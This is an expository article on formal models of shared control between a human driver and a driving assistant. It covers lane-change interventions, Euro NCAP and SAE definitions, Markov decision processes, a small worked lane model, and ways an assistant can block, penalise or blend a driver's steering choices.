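# Formal models of shared control between a driver and a driving assistant

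## What is shared control, and what does a formal model of it describe?

Shared control is an arrangement in which a human driver and an automated system in the same car, the assistant, both influence the car's movement during the same task. For example, a driver on a motorway signals and steers left to change lanes while another vehicle is alongside in the blind spot. Because of that vehicle, the assistant acts to keep the car in its lane. The car cannot make both movements, and the assistant overrides the driver by pushing the wheel back against the driver's hands and returning the car to the middle of the lane.

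Cars on sale already share control with the driver. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes one such function, called blind spot intervention. If the driver ignores a warning and starts to move into an occupied lane, the car brakes lightly or steers back into its own lane. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in May that the Tesla Model Y was the first model to pass the regulator's new tests, which cover this function among others.

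Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a test very close to the opening scene. In its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), the tested car travels at 50 to 90 km/h while another car, 10 km/h faster, overtakes it in the next lane. The indicator goes on about a second before the steering starts. Without an intervention, the front of the overtaking car would strike the tested car a quarter of the way along its length. The tested car passes if the two never touch. During the intervention, the hands on the wheel stay passive, like those of an inattentive driver, although the protocol also requires that a driver be able to override any intervention by the lane support system. The test therefore shows what happens when a driver signals and then yields to the intervention, but not the harder case of a driver who signals and keeps steering against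 it.

### Four kinds of assistance

Driving assistants differ in what they leave to the driver. A warning adds only information and leaves every action open. If a driver notices the blind spot light, looks over their shoulder and decides that the sensor is wrong, they can change lanes just as easily as they could without the warning.

An assistant that resists also leaves every action available to the driver but makes one of them harder to carry out, usually by putting torque on the steering wheel. Euro NCAP awards its "driver acceptance" points only if a steering robot can hold the wheel against the lane support system with at most 3.0 newton metres of torque, plus a tolerance of 0.5. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, 3 newton metres is about the pull of a 1.6-kilogram weight hanging from the rim, which most adults could overcome with one hand. Euro NCAP permits more torque when the car's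 sensors classify the driver as distracted.

Blocking keeps the driver's chosen action from taking effect. The driver can still brake, accelerate or stay in lane, but turning the wheel no longer moves the car over the line. Whether an assistant can do this through the steering depends partly on the hardware. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) notes that if driver and assistant are mechanically linked at the wheel, the driver can override the assistant by applying enough force. In a drive-by-wire car, where a computer connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, the assistant can override the driver.

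While the assistant has taken over, the driver has nothing to decide. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car earns points if it keeps steering and slows to a controlled stop or a crawl after the driver has stopped responding. It earns more if it also moves to the emergency lane.

A single product can use several of these in turn. Blind spot intervention starts with a warning and does something stronger if the driver carries on. Resisting and blocking can also look identical from outside. If a driver feels the wheel push back and lets go, the car stays in its lane in both cases, and only a driver who pushes harder finds out which it was. One reason for wanting a model is that it can describe what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, which a record of the trip doesn't include.

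### Sharing, trading and the SAE levels

Marcano and colleagues trace the first definition of shared control to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as when a driver steers through a bend while the assistant adds a little torque. They trade control when they work on the same task at different times, as when a driver switches on a system that steers by itself and takes the wheel back at the exit.

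In 2020, Marcano and colleagues judged that most advanced commercial systems traded control with the driver rather than sharing it, and that drivers trust such automation too much and fail to take over at short notice. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules for assisted driving reward a mixture of sharing and trading. The assistant must share control when the driver steers around a pothole inside the lane, by continuing to help with the steering. During a full lane change, it must stop helping and then resume by itself in the new lane, which is closer to trading.

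Definitions of "shared control" vary. Abbink and colleagues, whose definition Marcano and colleagues adopt, reserve the term for cases in which human and machine work continuously on the same specific task, both perceiving and acting, and either could do the task alone in ideal conditions. This excludes warnings and anti-lock brakes, and arguably also an assistant that steps in for two seconds and withdraws, though that brief intervention counts in the wider sense used above. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) swaps the definitions of shared and traded control, using "traded" for simultaneous action and "shared" for taking turns, although in most of the systems it reviews, both parties act at once.

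SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the best-known classification of driving automation, has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The system helps continuously with steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at Level 2. From Level 3 up, it performs the complete driving task while engaged. NHTSA notes that consumers cannot yet buy a car with Level 3 to 5 technology, so anyone who buys a car in the United States remains its driver.

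The levels do not measure how much power the driver has over the car, because SAE classifies only systems that perform driving tasks on a sustained basis. It excludes warnings and momentary interventions, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, because it holds that these do not change the driver's role. It adds that cars at any level may have them. (NHTSA nonetheless lists lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1.) The car in the opening scene could therefore have been at Level 0, where SAE would say the driver was performing the whole driving task, even though the driver did not get the lane they wanted.

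Authority, the power to settle what the car does whatever the other party chooses, is thus separate from the level of automation, and it can shift from one second to the next while the level stays the same. Responsibility can also be divided differently from authority. At Level 2, in Euro NCAP's words, the driver "retains full responsibility and shares control with the vehicle". Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes assistants that can clarify a driver's request, explain a manoeuvre or prepare the driver to take control, and observes that these abilities do not determine who performs the driving task or who serves as the fallback. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, had already criticised design methods that permanently assign each function to human or machine. In the lane change, the question is who prevails in this situation, given what each party is doing, and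 answering it precisely requires a vocabulary for situations and actions.

### States, actions, policies and games

A state describes everything relevant at one moment, such as which lane the car is in, where the other vehicle is, how fast both are going, and whether the indicator is on. The choice of what to include limits which rules the model can express. For example, Euro NCAP gives points to assistants that ease off when an attentive driver appears to be leaving the lane on purpose, but requires them to return to normal strength if there is a road edge, or oncoming or overtaking traffic. A model cannot express this rule if its states omit the driver's attention.

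An action is what a party does in one step. The driver might steer left, keep the lane or brake, and the assistant might warn, push back or do nothing, which also counts as an action. A transition is the change from one state to the next, given the actions. For example, if the left lane is clear, steering left leads to a state in which the car is in that lane. Some transitions are certain, while others have probabilities because, for instance, the vehicle alongside may or may not drop back.

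A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Steer left if the lane is clear, otherwise wait" is a policy, and so is "always steer left". A policy may involve chance, as with a driver who checks the mirror nine times out of ten. Wang and colleagues describe the driver with a policy that gives the steering as a function of the driver's intended path and the current state of the car and road.

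A Markov decision process combines these pieces for a single decision-maker and assigns a cost or reward to each step. It specifies the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of each possible next state *s′*, given the present state *s* and the action *a*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. If the assistant treats a driver who signalled a second ago differently from one who has only just signalled, the time since the signal has to be part of the state. The usual problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

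A game has more than one decision-maker. Each has its own actions and possibly its own objective, and the next state depends on what all of them do. The players need not be opponents. The driver and the assistant both do better without a collision, but the driver also wants to be in the left lane, and the designer may not have included that in the assistant's objective. If all players but one have fixed policies that depend only on the present state, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process. For example, an engineer who assumes that drivers always let go when the wheel pushes back has turned the game into a decision problem for the assistant alone.

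The players also differ in what they know. The assistant's sensors may have detected a vehicle that the driver has not seen, and the driver may not know why the wheel is pushing back. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) focus their formal analysis on such knowledge, because the performance of an automated system under human supervision depends on what the human knows about the system's past, present and future behaviour.

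### What one can work out from a model

A model's states and transitions can be used to determine whether a collision is possible. Starting from a given state, one follows every combination of actions to every state it can lead to and checks whether any of them is a collision. If the number of states is finite, the search ends with either a sequence of actions that leads to a crash or a proof that there is none. A track test cannot provide such a proof because it covers only some cases. For the signalled lane change next to an overtaking car, for example, Euro NCAP's grid has up to 25 combinations of forward and sideways speed, and the laboratory normally drives five of them, drawn at random from those the manufacturer expects the car to pass. However, the proof covers only what is in the model, so if the model assumes perfect detection, the proof does not cover a motorcycle that the sensors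 miss.

A formal model can also show which outcomes each party can force. A party can force an outcome if it has a policy that brings the outcome about whatever the others do. Euro NCAP demands that the car make no contact and that the driver can always override the assistant. If the driver can override every steering intervention, the driver can force the car into the next lane even when that lane is occupied, so an assistant that acts only through the steering cannot force the car to avoid a collision. Both demands can therefore be met only under some assumption about the driver's policy, and the test assumes that the driver's hands are passive. This makes the rules consistent, but a pass under them is a weaker result than it may seem.

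A rule that prevents collisions can also delay the driver. Suppose an assistant blocks lane changes into occupied lanes, and a vehicle alongside moves clear with probability one half in each second, so that a driver who waits for it loses two seconds on average. Let each lost second count as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 10,000. A driver who always waits loses 2 with or without the block, which never comes into play. A driver who steers without looking loses 10,000 without the block and 2 with it. Now suppose the sensor falsely reports a vehicle for three seconds in one lane change out of ten. The careful driver then loses an average of 0.3 seconds per lane change and gains nothing from the rule. With these invented numbers, the rule is still worth having across all drivers if it prevents a collision in more than about one lane change in 33,000. Whether the rule helps, hinders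 or has no effect on a given driver cannot be determined from the rule alone, because it depends on the driver's policy and the quality of the sensor.

Drivers notice other drawbacks of assistance besides lost time. In its assisted driving tests, Euro NCAP measures how much harder the wheel is to turn with the steering assistance on than with it off. A car scores nothing on this measure if turning the wheel with the assistance on takes more than 2.5 newton metres and more than twice the torque needed with it off. From 2026, Euro NCAP also scores how smoothly lane support works in everyday driving, in response to consumers' concerns about intrusive or unpredictable interventions. These drawbacks also affect safety, because a driver who finds them too great can switch the function off. To score points, the emergency lane keeping function must be on at the start of every journey and take more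 than a single button push to turn off.

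## How can a driver, an assistant and the traffic be written as one decision process?

The description needs a driver and an assistant, who share the car, and the traffic, which neither of them controls. Moses and Shamo divide human-automation systems in general into the same three parties. They treat the outside world, which they call the environment, as another agent, but one whose behaviour the others do not control. In their driving example, the agents are a speeding driver, the car, and everything else that matters, including the traffic lights and whether a police officer is watching.

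The scheme calls traffic an agent mostly for bookkeeping, so that everything the driver and the assistant do not determine can be assigned to a single source.

### From local states to runs

At any moment, each party is in a local state, which contains all the information that party has when it picks its next action. The driver's local state might include the view ahead, the mirrors and the feel of the wheel, and the assistant's might include the radar readings and the indicator. The joint state, which Moses and Shamo call the global state, is the triple of the driver's, assistant's and environment's local states. The environment's local state also includes relevant facts that the other two lack, such as the presence of a motorcycle that both the driver and the sensors have missed.

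The set of all conceivable joint states is the product *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ of the three sets of local states. Usually only some of these triples can occur. For example, if the dashboard and the assistant take the car's speed from the same sensor, no joint state has 50 km/h in one entry and 90 km/h in another.

Each party also has a set of actions and a protocol, a rule that gives the actions it may take in each of its local states. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011), which uses the same framework, requires at least one permitted action in every local state, so a party with nothing to do needs a null action. Unlike a policy, a protocol lists the options without picking among them. Because a protocol depends only on the local state, it must offer a party the same options in any two joint states that look alike to that party. Moses and Shamo's account of what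 an operator knows also relies on states that look alike.

The protocols of all parties together form the operation protocol. The joint action is the list of actions the parties choose. The transition function τ takes the current joint state and the joint action and gives the next joint state. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* explains that the protocols may allow many joint actions in a given state, but each joint action corresponds to a single mapping from states to states.

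A run is a complete history of joint states, *r*(0), *r*(1), *r*(2) and so on, in which each state follows from the previous one through a joint action that the protocols permit. A crash is possible in the model if and only if at least one run contains a crash.

### The lane model

The lane model applies this scheme to the blind spot scene with as little detail as possible. The driver's car is in lane ℓ, which is 1 or 2, and one other car stays in lane 2. The other car's position relative to the driver's car is *g*, a whole number from −2 (well behind) through 0 (alongside) to 2 (well ahead). The joint state is the pair (ℓ, *g*), so (1, −1) means that the driver is in lane 1 and the other car is just behind in lane 2. There are 2 × 5 = 10 states. In the crash state, (2, 0), both cars are in the same place and the run ends.

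All three parties perceive both ℓ and *g*, so their local states are three copies of the same pair. Only the 10 triples with matching copies can occur, out of 1,000 in the product, so writing the pair once is enough. A driver with a blind spot would have a coarser local state. If that driver could not tell (1, −1) from (1, 0), the driver's protocol would have to offer the same actions in both.

A joint action is a triple (*d*, *b*, *m*). The driver's action *d* is to keep or change lane, the assistant's action *b* is to allow or block, and the other car's move *m* is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint actions. The transition function is

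τ((ℓ, *g*), (*d*, *b*, *m*)) = (ℓ′, *g*′), where

- ℓ′ = 3 − ℓ if *d* = change and *b* = allow, and ℓ′ = ℓ otherwise;
- *g*′ = *g* + *m*, cut off at −2 and 2.

The expression 3 − ℓ swaps lanes 1 and 2. The assistant can block a lane change but cannot start one, and a block has no effect if the driver keeps the lane.

The driver and the assistant may each take either of their actions in every state except the crash state. The other car is restricted only when both cars are in lane 2, where it may not move to *g* = 0. It therefore cannot choose 1 in state (2, −1) or −1 in state (2, 1). Nine non-crash states with 12 joint actions each would make 108 pairs of state and joint action, but the restriction removes four pairs in each of these two states, which leaves 100.

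The restriction holds even if the driver is about to leave lane 2, because the person in the other car cannot know that yet. It also excludes rear-end collisions, which isolates the lane change here, but a general model of motorway driving would have to include them. Exactly three of the 100 pairs lead to a crash, and in all three the driver changes from lane 1 and the assistant allows it. They are (1, −1) with *m* = 1, (1, 0) with *m* = 0, and (1, 1) with *m* = −1. Under the protocol, the assistant can block the change in these states but does not have to, so when it should block is a separate question.

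Published driving models have used similar parts. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) has two lanes, two cars, one driven by a human, and a deterministic rule for the next state, but it also tracks each car's speed. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) divides a three-lane road into cells. *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022) combines the driver's action and the assistant's into a joint action. The driver speeds up, slows down, holds speed or moves left or right, and the assistant either gives an alert or does not. The assistant in that model can affect the car only by affecting the driver, whereas in the lane model it can stop the lane change directly.

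The 12 transitions from state (1, −1) are as follows.

| Driver | Assistant | Other car drops back (*m* = −1) | Other car holds (*m* = 0) | Other car gains (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | allow | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| keep | block | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| change | block | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| change | allow | (2, −2) | (2, −1) | (2, 0), crash |

Suppose a run starts in (1, −1). The driver tries to change lanes, the assistant blocks the change and the other car gains, so the next state is (1, 0). The driver then keeps the lane, the assistant allows this and the other car gains again, which gives (1, 1). The driver tries again to change lanes, the assistant allows it and the other car pulls further ahead, so the run ends in (2, 2), with the driver in the desired lane. If the other car had braked in that last step, with *m* = −1, the run would have ended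 in (2, 0).

The states alone do not record everything that happened. The first three rows of the table are identical, so the step from (1, −1) to (1, 0) looks the same whether the assistant stopped the driver or the driver never tried to change. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, deal with this by keeping a list of all actions so far in the environment's state, with the time of each and who took it. The list matters for working out later who caused what, but it makes the state longer with every step.

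### What determinism means here

The lane model is deterministic because each permitted pair of state and joint action has exactly one next state. The only uncertainty is in what the driver, the assistant and the other car will choose. In state (1, −1), a driver who decides to change lanes could end up in any of six states, depending on what the other two do in the same step.

On a real road, tyres slip and actuators fail, so outcomes are less predictable than in the model. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that determinism is a property of a model and never of the thing it describes. A deterministic model has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, which engineers value because it defines the correct behaviour. If a test car in state (1, −1) changes lanes despite a block, either the car is faulty or the model is wrong, because the model allows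 only one outcome.

A modeller can also keep the transition function deterministic by expanding the environment's set of actions. Suppose that a block sometimes fails because the road is icy. If the environment's action also specifies "grip" or "ice" in each step, there are 24 joint actions instead of 12, and each still leads to one next state. Determinism in this sense therefore rules out very little, provided the modeller has anticipated the conditions that affect the outcome.

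### Hidden actions and probabilities

Lee (2021) points out in *Determinism* that whether a model is deterministic also depends on what counts as an input. When the driver changes lanes in state (1, −1) and the other car gains, there are two possible next states if the assistant's action is hidden: (1, 0), an uneventful second in lane 1, and (2, 0), a crash. If the other car's move is hidden instead, a lane change that the assistant allows has three possible next states.

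When an action is hidden, the process is nondeterministic, so each state and visible action has a set of possible next states. *How to Work with Honest but Curious Judges?* (2009), a paper on security protocols, defines its transition function this way from the start. These sets are enough to establish that a crash can happen, but not how often it will.

To find out how often, one needs probabilities for the hidden choices. Let β(*b* | *s*) be the probability that the assistant takes action *b* in state *s*, and μ(*m* | *s*) the probability that the other car makes move *m*. If the two choices are independent given the state, the driver faces the transition probabilities

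P(*s′* | *s*, *d*) = Σ β(*b* | *s*) μ(*m* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all pairs (*b*, *m*) for which τ(*s*, (*d*, *b*, *m*)) = *s′*. Suppose that in state (1, −1) the assistant blocks with probability 0.9, and that the other car drops back with probability 0.3, holds with 0.5 and gains with 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) A driver who changes lanes then crashes with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, reaches lane 2 safely with probability 0.08, and stays in lane 1 with probability 0.9. With such numbers for every state and a cost for each step, the driver's problem is a Markov decision process.

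The same calculation works from the assistant's side, with probabilities for the driver in place of β. *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* does this by first training a driver policy, then training the assistant in an environment that contains that driver.

Both calculations assume that the other parties' policies stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this assumption fails when those parties are learning. A driver who has found that the assistant catches mistakes may stop checking the mirrors. The probability of a lane change in state (1, −1) then depends on months of experience that the state (ℓ, *g*) does not include, and an assistant that was optimal before the driver's habits changed may no longer be optimal.

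Sometimes there is no basis for assigning a probability. Zamir and Moses distinguish probabilistic choices from nondeterministic ones, for which the model specifies only the options. They fix all the nondeterministic choices first, then calculate probabilities separately for each way of fixing them. Suppose records show that this driver changes lanes in state (1, −1) one time in ten, nothing is known about the other car, and the assistant always allows. The probability of a crash in the next step is then 0.1 if the other car gains and 0 if it does not. Any single figure between these would require a guess about how likely the other car is to gain.

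### When the human's input does not move anything

In the lane model, the driver's choice is a direct input to the transition function. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models a person using a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles on a table, when the robot may have reason to prefer the other bottle. The joystick only sends the robot a signal. The arm's next position depends on its present position and the robot's action, so the transition function is *T*: *X* × *A*_robot → *X*, which does not include the human's action.

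They contrast this with collaboration, in which both parties' actions affect the outcome. If a person and a robot carry a table and push in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move, so the robot has a practical reason to take a stubborn partner into account. With the joystick it has no such reason, and a robot that optimized only for the task would ignore the human and go to its preferred bottle.

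For this reason Nikolaidis and colleagues made the reward depend on whether the human and the robot agree. The better bottle earns 11 and the other 10, and each step in which they pursue different bottles lowers the reward by up to 0.32, depending on how clearly the human can tell what the robot is aiming for. At the full penalty and without discounting, three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96, slightly less than the 1 gained by choosing the better bottle, and four subtract 1.28. The robot therefore earns more by giving in to a person who will hold out for four steps, but only because the designers chose a penalty of that size.

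The lane model is closer to carrying the table. If the driver wants to change lanes and the assistant blocks, the car stays where it is, and if the driver keeps the lane, the assistant can't move the car out of it. The driver's choice therefore affects the car's motion without any need for a penalty. A drive-by-wire car could be built to fit either model. If its computer treats the steering wheel as a joystick, reading the driver's input and then determining the steering itself, the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues describes it better.

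### What the simplicity costs

Ten states are few enough to check by hand, but the number grows quickly. Each further car in lane 2 multiplies the number of states by 5 and the number of joint actions by 3. With five other cars there are 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 states and 4 × 3⁵ = 972 joint actions, which make about six million state-action pairs before any restrictions. Recording whether the driver is attentive doubles the number of states, and remembering the last joint action can multiply it by up to 12. The table-clearing model of Nikolaidis and colleagues has 520 states for two bottles and three directions of movement, the product of 52 combinations of arm position and recent history, five levels of willingness to adapt, and two possible aims of the human. The number of observable states in their model grows as a power of the number of robot actions, with the length of the remembered history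 as the exponent.

Merging states makes the model smaller but usually makes it nondeterministic. If the lane model recorded only whether the other car is behind, alongside or ahead, it would have six states instead of ten. But when the other car is behind and gains, it could then be either alongside or still behind, so the next state is not unique even when all three actions are known. Lee makes the general point that deterministic models can be much larger than comparable nondeterministic ones, and that a safety property may be practical to verify only on the smaller model.

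A complete table of transitions is also awkward to revise. The rule that a lane change needs the assistant's consent affects 25 of the 100 pairs, those in which the driver changes lane and the assistant blocks. If blocks turned out to fail one time in ten, a modeller working from the table would have to correct all 25. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, therefore separate three stages: one party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the result determines what is executed. In their examples the machine proposes and the human accepts or refuses, but the lane model fits the same pattern with the roles reversed. They acknowledge that an ordinary transition function can express everything their framework can, and they prove that the resulting model is still a Markov decision process. The separation saves the modeller from having to find and change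 the same rule in many places.

Dividing time into steps loses whatever happens within a step. In the Euro NCAP test described earlier, the overtaking car is 10 km/h (about 2.8 metres per second) faster. If one unit of *g* is 5 metres, a step lasts about 1.8 seconds, and in that time the driver's car either changes lanes completely or does not move sideways. Real blind spot intervention often acts when the car has already begun to drift across. To describe a car that is steered back from the line, the lane model would need at least one more position between the lanes.

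Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, use a state of two speeds and two gaps that changes continuously instead of in steps. The car's acceleration is the sum of the driver's input and the assistant's, *u* = *u*_H + *u*_AV. The driver switches at random between two modes, for low and high task difficulty, which the assistant can observe only imperfectly. The model represents how strongly the driver and the assistant each accelerate or brake, which the actions "change" and "block" cannot. It has no separate action for blocking, but the assistant could cancel the driver's input by setting *u*_AV = −*u*_H, so the difference between assisting and blocking is one of degree. The model covers only speeding up and slowing down, on the grounds that steering is largely a matter of geometry once there is a gap.

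The last drawback is that everyone moves at once. In the lane model, the assistant chooses whether to allow or block without seeing what the driver does in the same step, whereas a real assistant reacts to the turning wheel. This is harmless here because blocking a driver who keeps the lane changes nothing, so the assistant can block in advance. It would matter if an unnecessary block annoyed the driver or made the wheel stiff. One could then split each step in two, with the driver moving first while the others take a null action. The state would have to store the driver's choice until the others respond, which adds two versions of each of the nine non-crash states and raises the total from 10 to 28.

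Treating moves as simultaneous also hides which car moves first. Lee gives the example of a stationary billiard ball hit from opposite sides by two others at the same moment. If the balls have different masses, Newton's laws allow more than one outcome, and the modeller's result depends on which collision is assumed to happen just before the other. Something similar happens in state (1, 0) if the driver changes lanes, the assistant allows it and the other car pulls ahead. The cars collide if the driver moves first, but not if the other car does. The transition function gives (2, 1), no crash, because it depends only on the cars' positions at the end of the step. It also gives no crash if the other car drops back instead. A more cautious modeller would count both cases as crashes, making five dangerous pairs instead of three.

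## In what ways can an assistant restrict a driver, and how do they differ formally?

Suppose a designer wants to discourage or prevent a lane change in state (1, −1) of the lane model, where the other car is just behind in lane 2. The designer can remove "change" from the driver's protocol, leave it available but have the transition function keep the car in its lane, penalize it, or use a weighted blend of the driver's choice and the assistant's.

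### Removing the action or blocking it

If the designer removes "change" from the driver's protocol, the driver can only keep the lane. To block the lane change instead, the designer leaves the driver's protocol unchanged and removes "allow" from the assistant's protocol in that state. In the table of transitions, a blocked change leads to the same states as keeping the lane, so both versions have the same three possible next states.

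The equivalence extends to whole runs. In any run with blocking, replacing each blocked "change" with "keep" leaves the sequence of states the same. Conversely, every run with the action removed is also a possible run with blocking, in which the driver never tries a blocked "change". So a proof that the car cannot crash under one version also holds for the other. The versions still differ in the actions they allow the driver. Over three steps in (1, −1), removal permits one sequence of driver actions, while blocking permits 2³ = 8, all of which move the car in the same way.

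Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar distinction for programs that learn by trial and error. Masking lets the program choose only among actions that a safety check has verified. Replacement lets it choose freely and swaps an unsafe action for a safe one before execution, which amounts to changing the transition function. With more than two actions, the two methods can produce the same set of movements but with different frequencies. Suppose a driver would change lanes with probability 0.6, brake with 0.3 and keep the lane with 0.1, and changing lanes is unsafe. Masking rescales the remaining probabilities, so the driver brakes with probability 0.75 and keeps the lane with 0.25. If replacement swaps the lane change for keeping the lane, the car brakes with probability 0.3 and keeps the lane with 0.7.

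For a car, blocking is usually the more accurate description. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) uses the distinction from supervisory control theory between controllable actions, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The paper assumes that the learning program never chooses a disabled action. But an assistant cannot stop a driver from trying to steer, so the attempt is uncontrollable, although in a drive-by-wire car the resulting movement is controllable. Removal suits an interface that can withhold the option, such as a car that changes lanes at the press of an on-screen button and hides the button when the lane is occupied.

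Removal also works badly in a blind spot. If the driver cannot tell (1, −1) from (1, −2), the designer has to remove "change" in both. The driver then loses a harmless option in (1, −2), where the other car is too far back to cause a crash in the next step. With a block, only the assistant needs to tell the two states apart.

### What a record of the attempt is good for

If the assistant can block lane changes, one extra bit in the state can record whether it blocked one in the last step. This doubles the number of non-crash states from nine to 18. The crash state isn't doubled because a crash never follows a block in the same step, so the total is 19. If the driver's protocol lacks "change", the driver never attempts a lane change, so there is no attempt to record.

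An attempt to change lanes is evidence of what the driver wants. Suppose half of all drivers in (1, −1) want to be in lane 2. In each step, these drivers try to change lanes with probability 0.8, and the others drift towards the line, which also counts as an attempt, with probability 0.05. After one attempt, the probability that the driver wants lane 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. After a step without an attempt, it falls to 0.2/1.15, or about 0.17. If the driver cannot choose "change", both kinds of driver keep the lane and the estimate stays at 0.5. An assistant with the better estimate could tell the driver when lane 2 is clear.

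Krasowski and colleagues found that the choice of record can also matter for learning. In one experiment, programs learned to balance a pendulum while a safety check replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The researchers trained some programs on the actions they proposed and others on the actions executed. With a discrete set of actions and PPO, an algorithm designed to learn from its own current choices, the check still intervened at an average rate of 0.28 after training on executed actions and 0.03 after training on proposed ones. With TD3, which can also learn from actions it did not choose, both rates were zero. So whether a learning assistant needs the record depends partly on the algorithm.

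The record also makes it possible to explain the event. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds to the Markov decision process a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the same arrangement as a causal diagram, where the agent's decision affects the state only through a second variable, the possibly overridden decision. For the blocked driver, the decision is "change", the executed action is "keep", and the car remains in lane 1. The car would be in lane 2 if the assistant had allowed the change, but still in lane 1 if the driver had chosen "keep". These comparisons support the explanation that the block kept the car in its lane, and measures of responsibility rely on similar ones. Under removal, the only available explanation is that the driver kept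 the lane.

Drivers need this information as well. Moses and Shamo analyse the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator edited the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the edit, but the display showed the new values. Her local state was the same whether or not the machine had registered the edit. In their framework, a person knows something only if it is true in every situation that looks the same to them, so she could not know that the machine was ready. They prove that no amount of knowledge about the machine would have let her detect the error reliably, and that the interface had to change.

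A driver whose lane change is blocked can see that the car is still in lane 1. In the lane model, nothing else stops a lane change, so a driver who remembers trying to change can infer the block. On a real road, the cause might also be ice or a steering fault, so the car would have to signal that the assistant had intervened.

### Putting a price on the action

A stiffened steering wheel makes changing lanes take more effort but doesn't change the transition function. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes haptic shared control as an arrangement in which the driver retains full control while the machine guides them, for instance by steering to keep the lane.

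How much a cost restricts a driver depends on how the driver weighs it. If the driver follows a logistic choice rule in which each unit of cost divides the odds of choosing an action by *e* (about 2.72), a cost of 2.54 lowers the probability of a lane change from 0.8 to 0.24. For a driver in a hurry, the same cost might lower it only from 0.99 to 0.89. No finite cost lowers either probability to zero. Krasowski and colleagues likewise class penalties in a learning program's reward as soft constraints, which usually lead to safer behaviour but give no formal guarantee. How real drivers respond to a stiff steering wheel has to be measured in experiments.

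### Blending the two parties' choices

Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, combine the policies of a human and an automated system. Let π_D(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the driver chooses action *a* in state *s*, and π_A(*a* | *s*) the same for the assistant. The blended policy is

π_DA(*a* | *s*) = *w*(*s*) π_D(*a* | *s*) + (1 − *w*(*s*)) π_A(*a* | *s*),

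where *w*(*s*), a number from 0 to 1, is the driver's weight in that state. Suppose that in (1, −1) the driver's weight is 0.3, the driver changes lanes with probability 0.8 and the assistant with probability 0. The blended probability of a lane change is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.24.

If the other car gains with probability 0.2, as assumed earlier, the probability of a crash in the next step falls from 0.16 to 0.048. Over ten such situations, the chance of at least one crash would still be about 39%. Even if the assistant never chooses the dangerous action, blending can still produce it unless the driver's weight is zero or the driver never chooses it either.

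The formula is equivalent to letting the driver's choice take effect with probability 0.3 and the assistant's with probability 0.7. In the lane model, an assistant that blocks at random with probability 0.7 produces the same 0.24. Jansen and colleagues blend probabilities because two actions, such as "up" and "down", may have no sensible average. Lane changes have the same problem, since a car halfway between "change" and "keep" would straddle the line.

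Blending can also do more than restrict the driver, because it can cause an action the driver doesn't want. If the driver wants to keep the lane and the assistant's policy is to change lanes, a driver's weight of 0.3 gives a lane change with probability 0.7. The assistant in the lane model cannot do this, because it can only allow or block the driver's actions.

The following table compares the four restrictions for the two drivers above, who would change lanes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.99.

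| Restriction in (1, −1) | What it alters | Lane change, 0.8 driver | Lane change, 0.99 driver | Can the model record an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | the driver's options | 0 | 0 | no |
| Block | the result of "change" | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Cost of 2.54 | the driver's reward | 0.24 | 0.89 | yes |
| Blend, driver's weight 0.3 | the executed action | 0.24 | 0.30 | yes, if it stores both choices |

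The penalty and the blend have the same effect on the first driver. They affect the second driver differently because that driver can choose to accept the penalty but cannot increase the weight on their own input in the blend.

### Finding the assistant's part of the blend

Jansen and colleagues look for an assistant policy that makes the blend safe enough while changing the human's behaviour as little as possible. In their main example, a wheelchair has to cross a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner that moves at random. The specification requires the wheelchair to reach the exit safely with a probability of at least 0.7.

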